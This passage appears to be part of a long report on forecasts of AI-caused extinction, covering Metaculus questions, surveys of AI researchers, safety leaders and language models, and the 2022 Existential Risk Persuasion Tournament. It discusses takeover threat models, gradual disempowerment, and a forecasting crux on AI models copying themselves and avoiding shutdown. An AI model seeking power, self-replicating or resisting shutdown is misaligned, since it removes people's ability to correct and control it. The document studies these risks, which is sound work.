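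*AI is not normal technology* criticizes a different step, in which Narayanan and Kapoor go from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is like earlier technologies. Effects could be gradual at first and then become sudden. The journalist Derek Thompson, who greatly admires the "normal" essay, describes the main way this might happen, with a model building a better model, which builds a better one still. Kapoor and Narayanan expect computing costs and the need for real-world data to limit this process. They admit they could be wrong and recommend early warning systems for the process, though they don't think any definition of AGI would serve as one.

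In a debate in Asterisk, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI must often learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, which limits how fast it can progress. Ajeya Cotra asks whether AI might instead learn in areas with plentiful data and transfer its skills to areas with little. If people begin to see new systems do unfamiliar jobs well without training on them, the speed limit is weaker than Narayanan thinks.

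Metaculus's 1% forecast is consistent with both sides of the dispute over whether AGI is a threshold. The chance of extinction within five years of AGI would be low if AGI is a threshold that humans handle well, and also if it isn't a threshold and those five years are much like any others.

### Gradual disempowerment and accumulating risk

Other people who doubt there will be a sudden threshold are more worried. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual disempowerment in which institutions hand over decisions to AI until nobody can realistically take them back, which could happen without any AI seizing power or even wanting it.

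The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, those who run institutions have less reason to care what ordinary people want. Competition then makes it hard to hold back, because a company that waits for human approval is slower than a rival that doesn't, and a government might fear that its army would be slower too. Each decision to delegate to AI can be reasonable on its own, but the people making these decisions may not see their combined effect until they depend on systems they can no longer replace.

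Risk could also accumulate through a series of smaller disasters. Cyberattacks, manipulated elections and failures of automated infrastructure might each be survivable but leave society less able to deal with the next one. Eventually, a shock that society could once have absorbed could cause a collapse. If risk builds up this way, there is no obvious date from which to count five years, and some of the harm may come before AGI.

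The simplest reply is that gradual change gives people time to notice and respond. Voters could tax AI companies, require human officials in important posts or keep AI out of the army, and they would have most of their political influence early on. This is a good reply to the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. It is less convincing if the benefits arrive immediately while the loss of influence is hard to see, because voters would have less power by the time they objected.

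AGI also matters to gradual disempowerment, because institutions can stop needing people only when AI can do nearly everything people do, which is roughly what AGI means. People's influence might start to decline before AGI and continue to decline long after it, but AGI would mark the point at which their work stopped giving them influence.

For either process to cause extinction, people would also have to lose the land, energy or food they need and be unable to prevent it. This could happen if institutions that no longer depended on humans ran the world, but it would probably take much longer than five years.

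### From a conditional forecast to a risk by 2035

The question gives the chance of extinction after AGI, but a policymaker may need the chance by a certain year. A simple estimate for the end of 2035 is:

P(extinction after AGI, by the end of 2035) ≈ c × (A + B/2)

Here c is the five-year forecast, A is the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and B is the chance that it arrives from 2031 to 2035. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, the whole five-year window falls before the deadline. If it arrives later, only part of the window does. On average, half the risk falls before the deadline in that case, assuming AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2031 to 2035 and the risk is spread evenly over the five years after it arrives.

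Metaculus users' AGI forecasts provide two sets of values for A and B. In October 2025, the median date was June 2033, and the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045. In the second half of 2026, the median was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Drawing straight lines between these points gives the approximate values below.

| AGI forecast | A | B | Risk if c = 1% | Risk if c = 13.2% |
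|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 37% | 18% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Second half of 2026 | 51% | 21% | 0.6% | 8.1% |

Expecting AGI about two and a half years earlier raises the estimated risk by a third. Using the October 2024 mean instead of a median of 1% multiplies it by 13. So for this deadline, disagreement about when AGI will arrive affects the estimate much less than disagreement about what it will do.

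The calculation uses the same c for every arrival date, which Metaculus users would probably reject. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports that they put the existential risk at 50% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 29% if it arrived in the 2030s, 12% between 2040 and 2060, and 8% after that. If an earlier arrival is more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare, a forecaster who moves AGI closer should also raise c, and the risk by 2035 would grow by more than a third. Yet between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, the forecast AGI date moved closer while the five-year extinction forecast fell from 2% to 1%.

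The 50% and 1% forecasts can both be true, because existential risk includes permanent disempowerment and has no five-year limit. But anyone who believed both would have to think that humans survive for at least five years in almost every case where AGI leads to catastrophe. It seems more likely that different people answered the two questions.

### What happens after the fifth year

The five-year window leaves out any extinction that happens more than five years after AGI. On Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), the median forecast from 71 forecasters for the date of the last death was February 2046. In October 2025, the median forecast for AGI was 2033, so the window would have ended in 2038. Together, these forecasts imply that more than half of the risk of extinction from AI falls outside the window.

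A constant 0.2% annual risk of extinction adds up to 1% over five years, which matches the Metaculus median, and 9.5% over 50 years. A forecaster who expected the danger to last 50 years could therefore answer 1% and still be very worried.

The five-year limit also affects scenarios in which an AI takes control early. The race ending of *AI 2027* would just fit, because people die less than three years after AI surpasses them. If the robot factories took ten years longer to build, the story would end the same way, but the correct answer to Aldred's question would be "no".

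Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, estimated the risk without a five-year limit. Its 11 participants gave a combined 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070. Individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%. The combined estimate was 23% among the five participants who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, before they joined the group. The difference from Metaculus's 1% must partly reflect the choice of participants and the fact that existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the time limit.

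*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* provides better evidence that the time window matters, because the same people considered different periods and outcomes. The skeptics and the worried participants were much closer together when they considered the next thousand years and included harms such as a large fall in population or human well-being, with the skeptics giving about 30% and the worried group about 40%. Some people who give a low probability of extinction in the short term may therefore still expect serious harm later, or harm short of extinction.

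Aldred's question also treats every outcome with survivors as a "no". Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024) had a median of 8.84 billion from 28 forecasters, who also gave a 3% chance of a population below 5 billion. A fall to that level within five years would almost certainly mean that billions of people had died. As part of the same series, the question assumes that AGI has not caused extinction, so the 3% excludes that outcome.

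### Nobody can collect on a "yes"

If humans go extinct, Metaculus won't score the question. This changes what a forecaster gains from answering honestly. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but nobody would be left to receive the penalty for wrongly ruling out extinction. For someone who believes the chance of extinction is q and announces p, that leaves only one part of the expected score:

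(1 − q)p²

Forecasters will see their scores only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of 0% scores best. Someone who thinks extinction is 60% likely would therefore get the best score they could ever see by forecasting 0%. Metaculus's scoring rules have this problem.

*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* points out that prediction markets also give traders a reason to bet against extinction, because a bet on it can never pay out to the person who made it. Linch mentions forecasters who joked about giving low probabilities because they wouldn't be around to get a bad score, and hopes they were only joking.

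Astral Codex Ten discusses whether forecasters are biased because nobody would be left to reward them for correctly predicting extinction. The bias is probably modest on Metaculus. A forecaster who predicts 1% could improve their Brier score by only 0.0001 by predicting 0% instead, and would have to wait until about 2036 for that improvement. The mean forecast of 13.2% also shows that many people ignored the incentive.

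The lack of a reward for careful work may be a bigger problem. A forecaster who spends a month on the question will probably score about the same as one who spends a minute on it and answers 1%. Poor incentives might help explain why Metaculus's forecasts fit together so badly. When Aldred's question stood at 7%, Metaculus users gave only a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity below 5,000 people by 2100, although that question allowed decades more. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found that one forecast gave human extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while others implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. A fall of that size could leave 400 million people alive, so both could be right, but only if humanity is very likely to survive such a disaster.

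Traders who correctly bet on human extinction won't be alive to collect. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to get around this with a Manifold question about whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. The question was due to close before then without an answer, so traders could still profit if the price moved their way and they sold in time. His version stood at 13% when a similar question without this feature stood at 5%. The difference might show how much the usual incentives lower the price, but Yudkowsky's readers may also be more worried than other traders.

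His design also has a weakness, because it pays people to predict what later traders will believe. If those traders are as badly informed as today's, a profit shows skill at guessing their opinions, not at forecasting extinction. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also tried to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome.

Metaculus will be able to score forecasts on other questions in Aldred's series if AGI arrives and humans survive. In 2026, for instance, the median forecast for the world's economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, which Metaculus could check against official statistics. A good record on such questions would show that a forecaster understood AGI's effects on the economy. It would be much weaker evidence that they understood the risk of extinction, since someone could predict growth accurately while knowing very little about what an AI would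 do once it no longer needed people.

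## Surveys of AI researchers, safety leaders and AI models

Anyone can choose to forecast on Metaculus, whereas a survey can start from a list of people. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in this way four times, most recently in 2024. It was slow to release the latest results, which were still awaited in March 2026 on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a question about them. The latest published answers date from October 2023.

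For that survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) emailed everyone they could reach who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version under the same title in October 2025.

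### Three wordings of one question

Each participant saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general version was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general version.

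| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22 points |

The means are well above the medians, as they are on Metaculus. On the general question, half the answers were 5% or lower, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

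The second version of the question (second row) drew higher answers than the first. Its answers should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. The gap of about three points is unlikely to be chance, and it also appeared in 2022. Naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

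Nearly everyone also answered another question, which assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. That mean is also hard to reconcile with the table. It is little more than half the mean for the general question, but it should be higher, because this question assumes that such powerful AI will exist and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Perhaps participants gave lower answers because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

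The mean estimate from the same group of researchers can be 9%, 14%, 16% or 19%, depending on the question. The medians vary less, at 5% or 10%.

### A hundred years or forever

The 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and left the median unchanged. Taken literally, the two means imply that almost all the risk falls within a century. Someone who accepted both and reached 2123 safely would put all later risk at (16.2 − 14.4) / (100 − 14.4), or about 2%.

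That could be what the researchers think. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2047, which leaves 76 years within the 100-year limit for things to go wrong. Someone who expects humanity either to lose control of AI soon after that or to learn to manage it permanently would give nearly the same answer with or without the limit.

But respondents may also have read the general question as being about the next few generations, in which case the time limit added nothing. Or they may have answered based on how alarming the idea seemed and hardly thought about time. No respondent saw both versions, so none had a reason to compare them.

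The last explanation has some support, because the researchers' answers about time were unstable elsewhere in the survey. They put even odds of human-level AI 17 years away when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for a date, but 34 years away when the survey named dates and asked for probabilities. The researchers also expected machines to be able to do every *task* by 2047 but every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

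This limits how well a government can use the figure to estimate the risk over the next ten years. Spreading 14.4% evenly over a century gives a hazard rate of about 0.16% a year, or 1.5% over a decade. But the same rate would add up to 79% over a thousand years, which is inconsistent with the answers to the general question. If the danger starts only when AI surpasses humans, the risk over the next decade could be close to zero or far above 1.5%, depending on when that happens. Respondents weren't asked for the risk year by year, and nobody can work it out from their answers.

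### Who replies

When 85% of the people invited to a survey don't reply, those who do may not be representative, which can distort the mean long before it distorts the median. Suppose that 10% of researchers put the risk at 50% and the rest put it at 2%, so the true mean is 6.8%. If the worried researchers are five times as likely to reply, they make up 36% of the replies, and the mean rises to 19%. The median stays at 2% unless they are at least nine times as likely to reply.

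An older survey shows how much results can depend on who is asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups how likely human-level AI was to lead to an existential catastrophe. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave a mean of 24%, while the most-cited authors in AI gave 8%. The overall mean was 18%, largely because the AGI group and a group from a philosophy conference supplied 115 of the 170 answers. Sixty-five percent of the AGI group replied, but only 29% of the most-cited authors did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many other skeptics declined for similar reasons, the results overstate the average expert's worry.

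In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys, Katja Grace argues that this kind of bias can't explain the 5% median. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and each participant received $50, which gave people with no interest in the risks a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them.

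Her best evidence comes from the researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part to warn people about AI, and their median estimate was also 5%.

This is a convincing defense of the median but a much weaker one of the 16.2% mean, which a minority of very worried people could raise substantially. It also can't correct for who becomes an AI researcher. People who think AI might kill everyone may avoid the field, or may enter it to make it safer.

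Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%. This may be because thinking about the arguments makes people more worried, or because worried people think about them more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. That is a reason to trust the 9% over the 5% only if exposure makes people better informed, but exposure might just surround them with people who are already worried.

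### Fifty-nine safety leaders

In February, the organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

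The leaders' median is five times the AI researchers', even though the leaders' question had a deadline and the general question put to researchers had none. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the leaders' question didn't mention AI and so also covered nuclear war and pandemics. The leaders also answered more than two years later, after much AI progress.

Selection probably explains much of the rest. People rarely build a career on preventing a disaster they think has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The organizers then chose whom to invite, the guests chose whether to come, and some respondents kept their answers private. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a certain set of ideas, given them essays by leading proponents of those ideas, and then polled them. An organizer accepted that the group was selected but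 doubted that the essays had much effect, since many attendees had probably formed their views long before.

None of this shows that the leaders are wrong. Oncologists also chose to work on cancer, and patients don't discount their opinions for it, but oncologists can compare their predictions with what happened to thousands of earlier patients. The leaders have no such record, so nobody can tell how much their 25% estimate reflects what they know and how much it reflects their reasons for taking the job.

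An audience at Harvard in March 2026 was even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who came to hear Nate Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The question was almost the same as the general one put to AI researchers, except that it assumed AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

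Soares co-authored the study, and his listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him by the end, so the figures from before he spoke better illustrate selection. At that point, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were asked about the same sentence in a 2024 survey.

### Extinction, disempowerment and round numbers

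The researchers, the safety leaders and the Harvard audience all gave a single probability for extinction and disempowerment together, so each figure is only an upper limit for extinction alone. In a comment, one safety leader put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

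AI Impacts lists this as one of the survey's main weaknesses. Some of the AI researchers' written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction, and Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the total. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of literal extinction after an AI takeover at around 25%. Applying that share to the researchers' 16.2% would put the chance of extinction at about 4%. Yet Grace and her co-authors reported the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and a reader who saw only the heading would take the whole 16.2% as the answer.

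Respondents also tend to choose round numbers, so a median can stay the same even when many answers change. Suppose 40% of respondents answer below 5%, 20% answer exactly 5%, and 40% answer above it. Almost a tenth of all respondents could switch from below 5% to above it without changing the median. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but that is weak evidence that opinions did not change. The mean for those outcomes fell from 14% to 9% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

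Some critics suspect that "5%" just means "very unlikely", and that many respondents would have chosen something like 0.001% if they were used to thinking about such small numbers. In one study, members of the public gave far lower answers when asked for odds instead of percentages. Grace replies that someone who means 0.001% and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that many people answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny chance. Her reply is a good argument against the idea that the typical researcher sees almost no risk, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular answer of 5% means 2% or 8%.

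### What 241 language models answered

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the survey of AI researchers, word for word. Kauk ran each model five times at each of its reasoning settings on 6 November 2026. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

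The 241 opinions nearly agree, but agreement is good evidence only when those who agree could have made different mistakes, and language models may make the same ones. They learn from largely the same text, which includes articles about surveys like this one, and 18% of the explanations they gave for their answers mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train models in how to discuss sensitive subjects, often by similar methods.

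A standard formula shows how little a large number of models helps. Suppose the errors in n estimates are all of about the same size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between the models' errors (ρ) is 0.5, the 241 models carry about as much information as two independent estimates. Even if ρ is 0.1, they carry less than ten would. Nobody can measure ρ without knowing the true probability, but it is probably high because the models share training data.

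Kauk similarly concludes that the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgment and is plausibly an average of what people have written. That would also explain why the models' estimates differ so much less than the researchers' do, since models trained on the same conflicting estimates would all give a figure somewhere in the middle when asked for one. The narrow range therefore doesn't mean that the risk is known to within a few points.

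More expensive models gave higher estimates. In Kauk's statistical model, the estimate for a typical language model rises from 7% at the cheap end of the market to 13% at the expensive end. Expensive models are usually more capable, so a better grasp of AI may lead to a higher estimate. They might instead be better at recalling what worried experts have written, or have been trained differently in how to answer. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, which is mild evidence against the first explanation, since more time should help a model that is working out the answer. Newer models also gave no higher estimates than older ones, although their estimates were closer together.

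Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. This would be a much better test than asking more models, but it would be expensive. A model could also still pick up the general mood from novels and news stories. The problem may get worse, because future models' training data can include earlier models' estimates of 10%.

Human respondents are not fully independent either. The safety leaders read many of the same essays and often know each other, so their 59 answers provide less information than 59 independent ones would. The AI researchers' errors are less likely to match, because they work in many countries and specialties and most had given the subject less thought. But they had all been exposed to the same year of news about ChatGPT.

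### What beliefs are evidence of

Grace's main argument for surveying researchers is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey shows that this is false. It also shows that researchers do not agree that disaster is coming, since 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Even so, 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

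The surveyed researchers seemed to worry about both extinction and present harms, although Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. When asked about 11 worrying scenarios for the next 30 years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality.

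A survey of this kind is much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction, which also depends on what governments and companies do and on how hard it is to kill everyone. Researchers can publish at a machine-learning conference without studying either subject. Averaging thousands of answers removes the errors that differ from person to person, but not any that the whole field shares.

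The mean answer to the general question also barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, rising from 15.7% to 16.2%, even though the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. If less time to prepare makes AI more dangerous, as Metaculus users thought, the mean should have risen more.

Asking about single steps in the argument may be more useful than asking about the total risk. Researchers in the survey estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043. The median researcher thought only one trait, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not. Carlsmith's argument also depends on power-seeking, and evidence about it can come from experiments on AI systems as well as from opinion.

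## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants had to do more than survey respondents, who can pick a number in seconds, don't have to defend it and gain nothing if it is right.

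All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and did the same for other threats. They also answered shorter-range questions about topics such as AI spending. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that his team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of AI risk had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to extinction.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and in the fourth, each team studied the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote about five million words explaining their answers, and the organizers offered prizes for good explanations.

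### Paying people to predict each other

Nobody can collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction, as Metaculus's question shows. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that ordinary tournaments work poorly for existential risk because forecasters wait so long to learn how accurate they were. The organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and scored better the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual answers.

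Suppose two participants both think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100. One predicts that the superforecasters' median will be 1% and the experts' 4%. The other expects more agreement and predicts 8% and 10%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. If the organizers add up the squared errors in percentage points, the first participant scores 0.62² + 1² ≈ 1.4 and the second scores 7.62² + 7² ≈ 107. Lower is better, so the first participant wins, although both hold the same view of the risk. The organizers can calculate these scores as soon as the tournament ends.

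Rewarding forecasters for guessing each other's answers can give them a reason to seek the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or build a serious model that gives 500 million. They win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all write 0 and win, and none of them would then gain by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always builds the model, they can match her only by building it too.

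In an experiment on questions whose answers later became known, people who had to predict others' forecasts were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but much weaker evidence that a group will be right about something nobody has experienced. If the forecasts people have to predict are wrong, they score best by making the same mistake.

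Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters no reason to use information that others lack. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That works for an obscure article, but not for an argument that everybody has read and most people reject. The tournament partly avoided the problem by asking for people's own forecasts separately, so they could disagree with the crowd without lowering their reciprocal score. But that score then rewarded their predictions of other people's forecasts, not their own forecasts of extinction.

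### A gap that shrinks with time

Hadshar gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts.

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' estimate as a multiple | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |

The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100. One reason is that AI could hardly kill everyone by 2030 unless AGI arrived very soon, and the two groups also disagreed about how likely that was. On another tournament question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and experts gave 9%.

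If all the extinction risk by 2030 depends on AGI arriving by then, the superforecasters' answers imply a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2030 given AGI, and the experts' imply about 0.2%. Dividing medians is a rough method, but it splits the 200-fold gap into a ninefold disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by 2030 and a 22-fold disagreement about whether it would cause extinction in the few years left. Over a longer window, the disagreement about arrival matters less, because someone who expects AGI late can still expect it within that window.

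The groups also differed on when the risk would arise. Superforecasters placed about 92% of the risk through 2100 after 2050, compared with 63% for the experts. A forecast that ends in 2050 therefore leaves out nearly all of the risk that superforecasters expected this century.

Forecasters also struggle to choose between very small numbers. Few people could explain why they answered 0.0001% instead of 0.001%, yet that choice changes the ratio tenfold. Karger admits that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events. Unlike the ratio, the absolute difference between the groups grows from 2030 to 2100, and it matters more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. Multiplied by today's population of eight billion, the difference is about 1.6 million expected deaths for 2030 and about 210 million for 2100.

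Superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed about the risk of a global catastrophe, in which over 10% of humanity dies. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, and AI experts gave it 12%. Extinction makes up 18% of the first figure and 25% of the second. So the two groups largely agreed about how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone, and disagreed mainly about whether one would happen.

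The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but the chance of nuclear extinction at only 0.074%. By these estimates, fewer than one in 50 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes.

Both groups gave extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, a chance of about 0.004% by 2100, so experts don't simply exaggerate every small risk. People can base that estimate on millions of years of evidence, whereas estimates for AI rest much more on judgement. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is in general rather than about AI.

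Despite the superforecasters' low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among different threats. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the survey after the tournament, and only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on any of the threats.

### Extinction if AGI arrives by 2070

Participants in that survey also gave forecasts that assumed AGI had arrived by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Under that assumption, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 1% among 78 superforecasters and 6% among 23 AI experts. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' estimate was little more than twice the superforecasters'.

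The same superforecasters had given AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100 without assuming AGI, and the experts had given 2%. Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed AGI. This comparison is flawed because the tournament question counted only extinction caused by AI, while the later one was about "the probability of human extinction", which could have any cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%.

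Taken literally, the superforecasters' answers imply that the arrival of AGI did not raise their estimate of total extinction risk. But many respondents may have been thinking only of AI, in which case the fourfold increase is real. On either reading, their median answer puts the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at no more than 1%, even if AGI arrives by 2070.

When the survey replaced AGI with AI transformative enough for the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, the experts' figure for 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' figure stayed at 1%.

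### What the teams argued

The most common argument against extinction was that it is very hard to kill everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people belong to tribes with no outside contact, twice the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. Another team compared remote villagers to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to exterminate either because neither poses a threat to it.

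Skeptical participants also expected people to fight back. An AI would need to take control of chip factories, mines and robots, which would give several nuclear-armed states the time and the motive to stop it. They noted that AI could also help defenders, for instance by speeding up vaccine design. Some doubted that AGI would arrive this century, since earlier predictions had failed and existing methods might need a fundamental breakthrough.

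Worried participants responded to the argument about logistics by saying that AGI could invent technologies nobody has thought of. The Existential Risk Observatory later gave a similar reply to RAND. That reply could rebut any list of obstacles, so it doesn't help estimate how likely extinction is.

As evidence of AI progress, they cited GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do simple arithmetic nobody had programmed into it. One team thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered the best systems of 2022 very unlikely. If AI also began to improve itself, they argued, it could become far more capable before people understood what was happening, and one careless developer might be enough to cause the disaster.

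The two sides also disagreed about how people would respond to AI. Skeptics thought governments would regulate AI and that nobody would let it run critical systems, because the danger would be obvious. Worried participants thought people would hand over those systems anyway because AI would run them more efficiently. Neither prediction requires much knowledge of machine learning, so the AI experts had no clear advantage.

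### Why few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion, even though they could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

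The first of these findings can be explained without bias, since someone who expects the danger to begin when AI surpasses humans has no reason to predict anything unusual in the next two years. The second is better evidence of bias, though perhaps only the ordinary kind that comes from talking mostly to like-minded people.

Participants gave more mundane reasons in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said they had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waited so long for comments that they forgot the details. Most of this participant's dozen teammates used anonymous usernames. Another said that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been working for months and was putting in less effort. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

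Dropout also affects how well the remaining experts represent their field. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risks may be more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% median therefore comes from 29 unusually committed experts, and the field as a whole might have given a different figure.

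### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and more time per person, this time as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, through staff at Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

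Participants forecast existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Matthews (2024) explains that this meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The definition excluded comfortable but permanent disempowerment, so this dispute is more closely about extinction than most surveys are.

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap.

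The groups then searched for cruxes, questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%.

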